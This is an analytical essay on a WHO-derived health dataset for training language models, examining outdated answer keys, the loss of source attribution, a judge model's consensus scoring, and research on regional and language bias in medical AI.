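- Multiple choice: S = 0.45Q + 0.25A + 0.20R + 0.10C
- Written answer: S = 0.25Q + 0.35A + 0.25R + 0.15C

The developers keep only items that score at least 4.5. None of the four components covers whether the advice is current or whether other health authorities agree with it. The formula can even reject a corrected item. If someone changed the sodium item's answer key to WHO's newer limit while the passage still gave the old one, the item and passage would share only a topic, which earns 2 points for relevance under the scoring guide. With full marks for everything else, the corrected item would score 4.4 and fail, while the outdated item could score 5 because it matches its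 passage.

Seven senior experts, some of them WHO officials, voted on the weights. In another check, 14 experts scored 14,010 items, 5% of the dataset, using the same criteria as the models. Their average score was 4.503, barely above the cut-off, so they probably scored a fair number of the retained items below it. The experts also judged how well each item fitted its passage, and an item with old advice can fit its passage perfectly.

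In the last step, the developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 247,599 training items and called the result Public-Model. This training makes the model more likely to produce the keyed answer and its reasoning when given the question. An item about sodium therefore teaches the model what to say about sodium, regardless of the source document's standing.

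### What a model can learn when the source is gone

The question-writing prompts ban phrases such as "according to the passage", which makes sense because a user will never see the passage. They also ban "according to" and "as recommended in", "including when referring to WHO, UNICEF, or other institutions". The prompts for written answers repeat this rule, and those for the reasoning tell the model to delete expressions that cite a reference.

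Suppose a training question is written from the passage "WHO recommends that adults eat less than 5 grams of salt a day." If the question asks what WHO recommends, the answer stays true even if a national authority sets a different limit. If it asks how much salt adults should eat, and the answer is "less than 5 grams," the model would learn WHO's recommendation as a fact about salt. When a user later asks for a daily limit, nothing in that training example would lead the model to mention WHO or say that another body might disagree.

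An institution's position can become an unattributed answer in this way, but whether it does depends on what else the model has learned. Qwen3-8B had already been trained on a great deal of text, some of which presumably connected the recommendation with WHO. Yan and colleagues' prompts establish a mechanism, but its effect is unknown because they did not test whether Public-Model names its sources less often than the original model.

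Some items in the dataset still name an institution despite the ban. The prompt for multiple-choice questions allows a direct question about what WHO recommends, as in the sodium item. Some banned phrases also remain. One item asks what counts as a "complete" smoking ban "according to the WHO FCTC" (the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty). Yan and colleagues do not report how many items name an institution, so the scale of the loss is unclear.

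The smoking item shows why naming the source can matter. Its answer key defines a complete ban as one that exempts homes and similar long-term residences. This is easy to accept as a treaty's definition but odd as a general statement of what "complete" means, and a tenant in a smoke-free building might reasonably object to it.

Place names can lose their meaning in the same way. One of the example questions in the prompts is about access to HIV treatment in "the African Region" in 2018. WHO's African Region excludes several African countries, including Egypt, Sudan and Somalia, which WHO assigns to its Eastern Mediterranean Region. A model trained on the figure without WHO's name attached might report it as a figure for all of Africa.

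The published items are labelled by language, subject, difficulty and format. They have no field for the source document's title, publisher or date, so someone who doubts an answer cannot trace its origin from the item alone.

### A salt limit that WHO has replaced

One mmol of sodium weighs about 23 milligrams, so the 100 mmol in the Spanish item's key is about 2,300 milligrams. That is equivalent to 5.8 grams of salt, which the item rounds to 6. In January 2013, WHO announced new guidelines recommending that adults consume less than 2,000 milligrams of sodium, or 5 grams of salt, a day (WHO, 2013). WHO repeated that limit in May 2026 when it launched a package of policies for reducing salt intake (WHO, 2026).

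| | Sodium, mmol a day | Sodium, mg a day | Salt, g a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, the key | 100 | 2,300 | 5.8 |
| WHO's current limit | 87 | 2,000 | 5.1 |
| Option B | 65 | 1,500 | 3.8 |
| Option C | 50–60 | 1,150–1,380 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Option D | 20–40 | 460–920 | 1.2–2.3 |

The figure in the answer key is about 15% above the current limit. A person who followed it would come to little harm, especially as the average intake worldwide is more than twice what WHO recommends. But the question is worded in the present tense, about what WHO recommends, and the reasoning given for option A is that it exactly matches the official recommendation. By 2026 that answer was at least 13 years out of date.

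The item also can't catch the error. None of the options gives the current limit, and 100 mmol (option A) is the closest to it. A model that had learned the right figure would probably choose A and get the same full marks as a model that had learned the wrong figure from this item.

The source is most likely an older document in the archive that reported WHO's advice correctly at the time. The passage may also have misstated WHO's position, in which case the quality check would have been just as likely to approve the error. The published pipeline checks for duplicates but has no step that compares items on the same subject and prefers the newest. If a later document produced an item with the 5-gram limit, both the old and new items could pass the quality check because each would match its own passage. The model would then train on both answers.

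This item names WHO, but attribution also has to include a date. "In an earlier guideline, WHO set a limit of 6 grams" would remain true after the guideline changed. The paper prints only a handful of items, so it is unknown how many others have the same problem.

### How the judge scores agreement with consensus

The judge is another fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B. It scores answers on accuracy, reasoning, completeness, use of terminology, insight and "Consensus Alignment", and the developers average the six scores. For Consensus Alignment, the prompt names the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) as examples of authoritative bodies, and gives the following scale.

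| Score | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts established medical consensus |
| 2 | Dangerous advice that breaks safety protocols |
| 3 | "Plausible but not the standard accepted view" |
| 4 | Lacks authority and sounds like opinion |
| 5 | Broadly agrees with the consensus, but vaguely |
| 6 | Uses outdated guidelines or terminology |
| 7 | Clearly reflects current standards |
| 8 | Aligns strongly, with no contradictions |
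| 9 | Embodies the consensus of the field |
| 10 | Aligns strictly with "implied CDC/WHO standards" |

A plausible minority view thus scores only one point more than dangerous advice and three points less than outdated advice. The old 6-gram salt limit could earn a 6, while a sound national recommendation that differs from WHO's could earn a 3. The description for a score of 4 could also discourage careful wording, because an answer such as "WHO recommends this, but some countries do otherwise" may sound more like opinion than a plain statement of WHO's advice.

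The word "implied" matters because the judge receives only the question, the key with its reasoning, and the answer to be marked, without any CDC or WHO guidelines. It has to infer the consensus from the key and from what it learned in training. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, supplied 85% of the 5,422 sets of scores used to train the judge, and human reviewers supplied 11%.

Another multiple-choice item asks for the most cost-effective way to help people stop smoking. The options are e-cigarettes, nicotine replacement therapy, brief advice from physicians, and mobile technology, and the answer marked correct is nicotine replacement therapy. The item's reasoning is that this therapy raises quit rates by 7%, the most among the standard options, compared with "only 3%" for brief advice, and that this effectiveness makes it the most cost-effective.

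Judging which intervention is better value requires costs as well as quit rates. If both figures are percentage points, nicotine replacement produces 70 extra quitters per 1,000 smokers and brief advice produces 30, so nicotine replacement is better value only if it costs less than about 2.3 times as much per smoker. If, for illustration, a few minutes of advice cost $2 and a course of nicotine replacement cost $50, each extra quitter would cost about $67 with advice and $714 with nicotine replacement. The key might still be right where nicotine products are very cheap and physicians' time is expensive, but the reasoning includes no prices.

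Two large models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, chose brief advice. They gave nearly the same reason, that it costs little and reaches many smokers during ordinary visits, and both cited WHO's tobacco-control package, MPOWER. The judge scored them as follows.

| | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Consensus Alignment | 2 | 6 |
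| Terminology | 7 | 7 |
| Insight | 5 | 5 |

Every score matches except the one for consensus. A 2 on the judge's scale means dangerous advice, which poorly describes a doctor telling a patient to stop smoking. The judge's stated reason was that GLM-4.7 had contradicted WHO and CDC consensus. It gave Kimi some credit for citing WHO and CDC guidelines, but marked it down for conflicting with the consensus "embedded in the reference text". This suggests that the judge was treating the answer key as the consensus.

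Both models' reasoning also shows that they were asked for the best option "according to the text", a phrase missing from the published question. Kimi's reasoning includes a remark that no text was provided. The models' answers are better read as reasonable responses to a question whose context the pipeline had removed. Yan and colleagues instead present the case as a failure by the models and say the models invented support for a common-sense answer that was wrong in context.

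One case is not enough to tell how often the judge is this inconsistent. In a test on 100 answers marked by experts, the judge's scores differed from theirs by about 1.4 points on average and closely followed the same pattern. When the judge scored each answer ten times, its scores varied by more than three points for fewer than 4% of the answers. Because the experts used the same scale, their agreement with the judge shows that it applies the scale much as a human would, but not whether the scale is a good one.

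### When health authorities disagree

A score of 10 requires strict alignment with "CDC/WHO standards", but the two bodies don't always agree. They recently disagreed on hepatitis B for three months. The virus can pass from mother to child at birth, and babies infected that early often stay infected for life. WHO's *Hepatitis* page calls for vaccinating all newborns, with the first dose within 24 hours of birth.

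The United States had a similar policy until December 2025. On 5 December its vaccine advisory committee voted eight to three to stop recommending the dose at birth for every baby, and the CDC adopted the change on 16 December, according to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*. Under the new guidance, if the mother has tested negative, parents decide with a health worker when to begin vaccination. For babies who do not get the dose at birth, the committee suggested waiting until at least two months of age.

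A federal court put the change on hold on 16 March 2026. The order mostly returned the US schedules to their January 2025 versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*. In October, a government lawyer asked an appeals court to overturn part of the order (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The case was unresolved and the earlier recommendation was still in force on 3 December, when Levin-Scherz (2026) wrote *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*.

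| Period | WHO's advice | CDC's advice if the mother tests negative |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 December 2025 | First dose within 24 hours for all newborns | First dose at birth |
| 16 December 2025 to 16 March 2026 | The same | Parents decide with a health worker |
| Since 16 March 2026 | The same | First dose at birth, under a court order |

Suppose a model had advised vaccinating every newborn within a day of birth. In November 2025 that answer would have matched the advice of both WHO and the CDC. In January 2026 it would have matched WHO's advice and contradicted the CDC's, and by April it would have matched both again. The medical facts did not change during this time. A judge built on WHO documents would probably have rated the answer by WHO's position throughout, but the scale includes no instruction for cases where the two bodies disagree, and Yan and colleagues do not report testing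 such a case.

In this dispute, siding with WHO would have been sensible. CIDRAP's *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation* reports that Joseph Hibbeln, a member of the US committee, complained that the committee had seen no evidence about starting vaccination before or after two months. Researchers later simulated 3.6 million US babies over 20 years. Compared with vaccinating all of them at birth, waiting two months raised chronic infections by 19%, and leaving the decision to parents and health workers raised them by 83%, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. These are projections from a simulation, but they are consistent with WHO's advice.

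Malaysia's health ministry also followed WHO, citing its recommendation when it kept the birth dose despite the American vote (Malay Mail, 2025). A model that treated the CDC as the world's standard would have given the wrong answer for Malaysia throughout the winter.

Other countries also depart from WHO's approach. More than 115 countries include the birth dose in their schedules, according to WHO's *Statement on the planned hepatitis B birth dose vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). But POZ, a magazine about HIV, reports that most high-income countries where the virus is rare choose which newborns to vaccinate at birth based on their risk. This can work if nearly every pregnant woman is tested and the result reliably reaches the hospital. Demetre Daskalakis, a former CDC official, told the magazine that neither is assured in the fragmented American system. The best policy therefore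 depends partly on how well a country's clinics share information, and a judge that gave the risk-based policy a 3 everywhere would be treating a local judgement as universal.

Even US vaccine advice has become harder to define. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) notes that states are increasingly separating their vaccine policies from federal recommendations. A model's answer could therefore be correct for one state but contradict another state's policy.

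### Why score consensus at all?

Models can give wrong medical answers in fluent, professional language. In the examples that Yan and colleagues publish, such answers earned terminology scores of 6 to 8. One version of Qwen3-8B stated that 60% of boys aged 13 to 15 in Pakistan used smokeless tobacco, when the figure in the answer key was 6.4%. Its answer scored 7 for terminology and 2 for consensus. A judge that looked mainly at style and coherence would reward such an answer.

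A separate score for consensus can also catch harmful claims that the answer key does not cover. Suppose the key to a question about measles gives the vaccination coverage needed to prevent outbreaks. A model might give the right percentage and then add that the vaccine causes autism. The accuracy score might miss the addition because it measures the match with the key, but the consensus score should catch it. Developers should want to penalize disagreement with the consensus when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is here.

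The scale is problematic because it handles very different kinds of claims the same way. How tuberculosis spreads is a factual question, while the decision to vaccinate every newborn on the first day also depends on how much a country trusts its testing. WHO marks part of this difference by labelling recommendations strong or conditional under GRADE, but the judge's scale does not use those labels.

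The penalty is large enough to affect which model a developer prefers. The final score is an average of six scores, so an answer that falls from 10 to 3 on consensus loses about 1.2 points overall, which is more than Public-Model's improvement on the full test.

### What training changed

Public-Model averaged 6.619 out of 10 on the 27,511 test items, against 5.934 for the original Qwen3-8B, a gain of 0.685. It ranked third among the models tested, behind the much larger GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But in a separate comparison on 2,000 items from the same test set, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.042.

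| Model | Test items | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27,511 | 5.934 | 6.619 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,000 | 6.490 | 6.532 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,000 | 5.773 | 6.382 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,000 | 6.134 | 6.565 | 0.431 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,000 | 5.467 | 6.760 | 1.293 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same in both comparisons. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the untrained model, which scored 0.556 points higher on the smaller sample. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because even if individual scores were spread as widely as a ten-point scale allows, the average of 2,000 randomly chosen items would rarely miss the true average by more than about 0.2. The two comparisons probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the developers prompted the untrained model, but Yan and colleagues do not explain the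 discrepancy. Until someone does, the larger figure is weak evidence of how much this model learned from the WHO material.

The gains for the other models are harder to dismiss, but most of them came early. With a tenth of the training items, Qwen3-4B had already made about three-quarters of its eventual improvement, and Qwen3-14B about 70%. Perhaps the models were largely learning what a good answer was supposed to look like, since the gains might have built up more gradually if they had mainly been absorbing facts from tens of thousands of documents. If so, a model could pick up a confident style without sources faster than any particular WHO recommendation. This is only a guess from the pattern of results, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

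After training, Qwen3-8B's scores rose on three medical datasets but fell by 0.42 on publichealth-qa, a separate set of public health questions. These comparisons also use the six-part average, so a rise could mean that a model had become more accurate, more thorough or more inclined to repeat the positions in the keys.

Qwen3-8B often agreed with the archive even before this training. On 1,000 multiple-choice items, it chose the keyed answer 85.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for Public-Model, a difference of about 19 questions. Many of the items test common knowledge, and some have wrong options that are easy to rule out. Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may also have included WHO's text or summaries of it. A developer who left GlobalHealthAtlas out of training would still have a model that usually gave the WHO-derived answer.

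### Languages and the developers' own warnings

English dominates the dataset, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that models do worse in the languages with the fewest items. But Public-Model did no worse in the larger non-English languages than in English, averaging 6.70 in English, 6.74 in Spanish and 6.86 in Chinese.

A good score in Spanish shows that a model reproduces the Spanish answer keys, including the old sodium limit. It is little evidence of whether the advice suits Peru or Guatemala. The sodium item combines a WHO limit with a figure from Australia and New Zealand, and contains nothing specific to a Spanish-speaking country. Using seventeen languages can spread one institution's position to more readers without adding anyone else's position.

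Yan and colleagues write that their reliance on WHO documents may introduce an "international policy-oriented bias" and underrepresent local health care, particularly in the Global South. They add that the policy frameworks of international organizations may overlook traditional medicine, and that a model might carry over the "normative biases" of its sources on reproductive health, immunization and substance control. They also expect the archive to overrepresent well-funded diseases and underrepresent primary care, which fits the pattern of donor funding behind WHO's guidelines.

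They propose using more regional sources, sampling that accounts for gaps in coverage, and future audits of fairness between regions. They warn that adding guidelines from outside WHO would require careful vetting, and they intend the dataset for research evaluation only.

Yan and colleagues know the material well, but they did not measure the bias they warn about. They did not compare a model's answers with national guidelines, ask it the same question about several countries, or count how often it presented a WHO position without naming WHO. They also ran no test that could separate the effect of WHO's documents from that of the models' other training data.

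## Do medical models serve some regions worse, and are these documents the cause?

Other researchers have run some of those comparisons, mostly on general-purpose models whose training data are secret. They found large gaps between languages and, in one specialty, a strong preference for American guidelines. None of their experiments varied the amount of WHO text in a model's training data, so the evidence on whether that text contributes to the gaps is indirect.

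### When an answer should depend on the place

Some medical answers should differ between countries. A fever suggests malaria in much of Uganda but seldom in San Francisco. Drug resistance can rule out a treatment that works elsewhere, and a clinic without a scanner needs a plan that does not start with a scan. Patients may also arrive at a different stage of illness. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) notes that people with cancer in Africa typically seek care much later than those in Western countries, which affects what a doctor should do at the first visit.

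Guidelines can differ between countries even when doctors have read the same studies. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give clot-dissolving drugs. French and Korean protocols favour an early MRI scan, which reveals more about the cause and likely outcome. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, and add that French malpractice law judges doctors by what a reasonable clinician working in France would do.

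### Should answers match across languages?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*.

Those who want models to answer consistently across languages argue that medical facts do not depend on language. They usually translate an existing test and keep its answers. For example, developers who extended a Spanish medical licensing exam to four languages kept the Spanish physicians' answers in all of them without consulting doctors from other countries. A model that answers differently in another language then loses marks, whatever the reason for the difference.

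Those who want adaptation reply that a language comes with a culture, a health system and local guidelines, so a correct answer in one language may be a poor one in another. Some of their evidence, such as the Africa Health Check benchmark, concerns traditional medicine, but the argument also applies to ordinary clinical guidelines. For instance, the tool used in the United States to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis has about 10 variables, while the one used in German-speaking countries has more than 50.

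Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. Among medical professionals, 65% of those in Germany chose consistency, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. On average across the three countries, 61% of language-technology researchers and 19% of anthropologists chose it. The survey included nobody from a low-income country, where the choice may matter most.

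The two options also left out an attractive third one, in which a model bases its advice on where the patient is, whatever the language of the question. Adaptation, as the survey worded it, meant following the medical approach that goes with the language of the question. But a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca, as Bui and colleagues point out. Under the third option, a model would tell a Turkish speaker in Berlin, in Turkish, about the German cancer screening programme.

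On this view, a model should give consistent answers to questions such as how a drug works, which have one answer everywhere. Its advice on screening ages, first-line drugs or where to seek care should depend on the patient's location, though language and culture can still affect how it explains that advice. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates these kinds of question, and no study of whether either approach leaves users better off.

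### An American default in medical imaging

Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 fictitious cases for which an American medical society recommends a different approach to imaging than a French, British, Canadian or European society does. In March and April 2025 they gave them to GPT-o3 from OpenAI, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeek R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

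When a question in English named no guideline, each model followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. This is hard to call a mistake, because the question gave no country and many people who write in English are American. When the question was in French, the models still followed the American guideline in 24 to 26 cases, which is harder to defend.

The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The table shows how many of the 30 answers followed it.

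| Model | American guideline named | Other guideline named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| GPT-o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |

The models probably had not learned the other guidelines well enough to recall them. If they had, and were only defaulting to the wrong country, naming the guideline should have solved the problem, but it didn't. Most of the errors disappeared when the researchers attached the document, so the models could apply the guidelines when given the text.

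MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, had the same weakness. When prompted in English to use a named guideline, it succeeded in 15 of 30 cases with American guidelines and in one of 30 with guidelines from elsewhere.

The researchers chose cases where guidelines conflict, so these numbers do not measure how often a model would mislead a French radiologist in ordinary work. When guidelines agree, defaulting to the American one does no harm. All of the guidelines came from wealthy countries, and none came from WHO.

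### Separating language from location

A newer study, *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026), varied language and location separately. Wong described an imaginary 38-year-old patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The patient had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea, which can have a minor cause or be a sign of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong counted how often the model recommended an emergency room, then repeated the test with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

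| Language | No location given | United States given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Arabic | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Chinese | 6 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Spanish | 4 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Hindi | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Japanese | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, so it had apparently understood them. When it translated the Japanese message into English before answering, it recommended an emergency room 11 times. In English, placing the patient in Tokyo reduced these recommendations from nine to two, and placing the patient in Mumbai reduced them to zero.

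Wong concludes that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and then applies that country's habits. This fits the first column fairly well, but not the second. If language mattered only as a clue to location, stating the location should have made the six languages agree. Instead, their range widened from 0–9 to 12–29, so language had an effect that the guessed country does not explain. Perhaps the model treated a Chinese speaker in the United States as a visitor with no regular doctor.

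Wong tested one model on one set of symptoms and had no doctors' answers for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which advice was right. It is also unclear why Japanese changed Gemini's advice so much when French barely changed the imaging recommendations, because the models, dates and tasks all differed.

Outside medicine, *Location Not Found* (2026) found that models also tend to assume a country when a question doesn't name one. They often gave the American answer to questions about government and infrastructure. On sport, retirement and other cultural topics they mostly did not, but they favoured the most populous countries that spoke the question's language. If models treat medical questions the same way, a patient in a small Spanish-speaking country could receive advice meant for a larger neighbour, even from a model with no American bias.

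A patient's location can also affect a model's accuracy for good reasons. *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemini Ultra identified tropical diseases less often when the patient descriptions gave San Francisco as the location. A doctor would also be slower to suspect a tropical disease there. The drop was smallest when the description included the patient's risk factors along with the symptoms, as one would hope.

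### Tests in twelve languages

The largest comparison of languages uses GlobMed, a dataset of more than 800,000 medical items in 20 languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used part of it to test 56 models in 12 of the languages. Nearly all of the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in each test's original language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall averages, at about 77%. GPT-5 averaged 76%, which probably understates its ability because Yang and colleagues set it to use minimal reasoning.

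GlobMed's tests are translations, mostly of exams and other existing datasets. One of them, MedQA, comes from US medical licensing questions, and two others come from Spain. A high score in Swahili therefore means that a model can read Swahili and pick the answer an American or Spanish examiner would mark correct. The model may still be unable to answer questions about the drugs that Tanzania's health ministry recommends. The language scores that Yan and colleagues report for GlobalHealthAtlas have the same limitation.

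The gap is still a serious problem for anyone who cannot ask in English, but developers can narrow it. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on GlobMed and raised its average from 44% to 62%, with large gains in the African languages. However, several existing medical models did worse than the general models they were built from, some by more than 20 percentage points.

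### Questions written in Africa, and HealthBench

AfriMed-QA addresses regional differences more directly because people in Africa wrote it. Olatunji and colleagues collected 15,275 questions and answers in English from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. They asked clinicians for questions relevant to African health care and excluded material from American exam preparation. They tested 30 models available in 2024.

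GPT-4o did best on the experts' multiple-choice questions, scoring 79%, which was 8.9 percentage points below its score on MedQA. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the gap was 5.6 points. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have favoured Western medicine, but the African questions may also have been harder. The models may also have seen some of the MedQA questions before, since these had been public for several years, whereas the African ones were new.

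Gaps in regional knowledge alone do not easily explain some of the results. Models scored higher on questions that mentioned an African place than on those that did not, apparently because trainees wrote most of the former and their questions were easier. Scores also differed between South African and Nigerian questions, but paediatrics, a difficult subject for the models, dominated the South African set. More than 60% of the experts' multiple-choice questions came from West Africa, so the overall score is a weak guide to performance on questions from the rest of the continent.

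The scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (McCullum, Agassi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared models with human experts and found that developers had already discontinued 54% of the models in those studies. Newer models may have closed the gap on AfriMed-QA, but a better exam score would not show that they had learned to follow local guidelines.

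HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health scenarios, has a global health theme. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), this theme measures whether a model adapts its advice to settings with different resources, norms and diseases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.398 on the theme and 0.479 overall. When *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) repeated the test in Japanese, the scores fell to 0.338 on the theme and 0.446 overall, and global health had the largest drop of the seven themes. The theme's score combines 1,098 scenarios from different settings, so it cannot show whether the model does worse for Kenya than for Norway.

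HealthBench may also penalize good local advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost points on HealthBench because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law. Tuning the chatbot to raise its score would have made it less useful to these women.

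### Whose attitudes do models reflect?

Medical advice also depends on what people value, and models may reflect some populations' values better than others'. In *Implicit bias in digital health*, Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025) put 42 questions from the World Values Survey to two American models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3). They asked each question 100 times in English and Chinese and compared the answers with those of people in 10 countries. Many of the questions were about family, education or social trust, which the researchers treated as proxies for attitudes to health.

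They scored the match, or fidelity, as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the distribution of a population's answers, Q the distribution of the model's, and M the average of the two, then:

Fidelity = 1 − √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the score ranges from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

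One question was whether a government should raise health spending or cut taxes. In China, 60% of people preferred health spending. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek chose it 72% of the time, for a fidelity score of about 0.89. Qwen chose it every time and scored only about 0.51, even though that was the majority view. A low score can therefore mean that a model keeps repeating one answer, not necessarily that it has adopted a foreign view. Such repetition was common, as the models gave their most frequent answer more than 80% of the time on average.

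With English prompts, GPT-5 had a median fidelity of 0.63 for internet users and 0.58 for people who did not use the internet. All four models also matched better-connected countries more closely, although ten countries are too few for a firm conclusion. The prompt language affected fidelity for some models. DeepSeek's fidelity for China was 0.60 in Chinese and 0.47 in English, while GPT-5's fidelity for the United States hardly changed with the language.

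GPT-5's default fidelity for Lebanese women over 50 was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.66 when Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as such a woman. The model had evidently learned something relevant that its default answers did not reflect, which is the opposite of what happened with the imaging guidelines. Telling a model where the patient lives may therefore correct its assumptions about attitudes or emergency care, but it cannot supply a guideline that the model never learned.

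The study calls for some caution because at least one detail of its methods must be wrong. Gao and colleagues say they used the latest models available in May 2024, but neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro existed then.

### Which training text is responsible?

General web text is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues note that more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, came from English sources. A similar imbalance in newer models could explain why French and Chinese developers also produced models with an American default. Bazerbachi and colleagues consider uneven training data "almost certainly" the main cause, and suspect that human raters who judge answers by American standards make it worse, but they tested neither idea. The amount of specifically American text, not just English text, probably matters too, because the models also favored American guidelines over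 British and Canadian ones.

Medical journals could push models in the same direction. They made up most of Meditron's medical training text, far outweighing its WHO documents. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations. No other country reached 15%, even in its own national guidelines. So a model trained on guidelines from many countries would still learn from a good deal of American evidence.

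Exam questions are a more specific possible cause, since developers use them both to train models and to choose between them. GlobMed shows that training on translated exam questions makes models better at answering such questions. No one has tested whether it also makes their advice more American. If it does, a Swahili speaker could get more fluent answers that are less suited to Tanzania.

The best evidence that models have learned from international documents comes from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. They then tested eight models on recognizing the recommendation, naming its source guideline, and applying it in a conversation with the answer removed.

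| | Lowest of the eight models | Highest of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the recommendation | 71.1% | 89.6% |
| Named the guideline | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Applied the recommendation | 21.8% | 63.2% |

Most models were best at naming guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and WHO, so they know WHO's titles, at least, better than those of most other bodies. GPT-5 lost its usual lead over DeepSeek and Qwen on guidelines from mainland China, which suggests that the Chinese developers had used more Chinese material. But familiarity with WHO's guidelines does not show that models apply them in the wrong places. The collection has no national guidelines from Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so Tan and colleagues could not test whether WHO's advice displaces local advice there.

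GlobalHealthAtlas removes institutions' names from training questions, but these eight models also often recognized a recommendation without being able to name its source. A model can apparently lose the link between advice and its source even without an instruction to remove names.

American web pages, journals and exams should push models towards American advice, while WHO documents should push them towards WHO's advice, even for countries that have chosen something else. The clearest default found so far, in imaging, was American and involved no WHO guideline. This shows that a large geographic bias can arise without WHO's documents, but it doesn't rule out their having an effect on subjects where WHO is a major source, such as malaria.

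Many errors would have more than one possible source. An obesity cut-off of 30 for an Indian patient, for example, could come from WHO's standard or from local practice. To identify the source, researchers would need questions on which WHO, the United States and the patient's own country all give different answers.

### The case that WHO text helps

WHO documents may make models less biased towards rich countries, because they cover diseases that other medical text neglects. The tests developers use also neglect some of these diseases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 39 of the health benchmark queries it analysed (0.21%) were about malaria and 25 (0.13%) about tuberculosis, compared with 365 about COVID-19. If developers' training data are similarly unbalanced, even a small amount of WHO text could greatly increase their coverage of these diseases.

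Researchers already rely on WHO to fill this gap. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) compiled a list of tropical diseases from sources such as WHO, the Pan American Health Organization and the CDC, then used it to create 52 imaginary patients for its test questions.

Asiedu and colleagues later came close to testing this idea. They built a larger test by having a language model vary the patients' backgrounds and symptoms in the original 52 cases. Gemini Ultra identified the diseases in the new cases significantly more often when it was given the original cases as examples. A small amount of text derived partly from WHO material had improved its answers on neglected diseases. But the new cases were variations on the examples, with the same diagnoses, so some of the improvement may have come from matching a case to its original. The examples also drew on the CDC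 and other sources, and nobody tested the WHO material separately.

Training on WHO text could improve a model's diagnoses without improving its treatment advice for a particular country. The model might flag possible malaria in a patient it would otherwise have treated for flu, but then, because of the same text, recommend a drug that the patient's country has stopped using. The WHO text could still be worth including, depending on what the model would have recommended without it. For a country with few published guidelines of its own, that may well be American advice written for hospitals with equipment the country lacks.

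### Harm to patients

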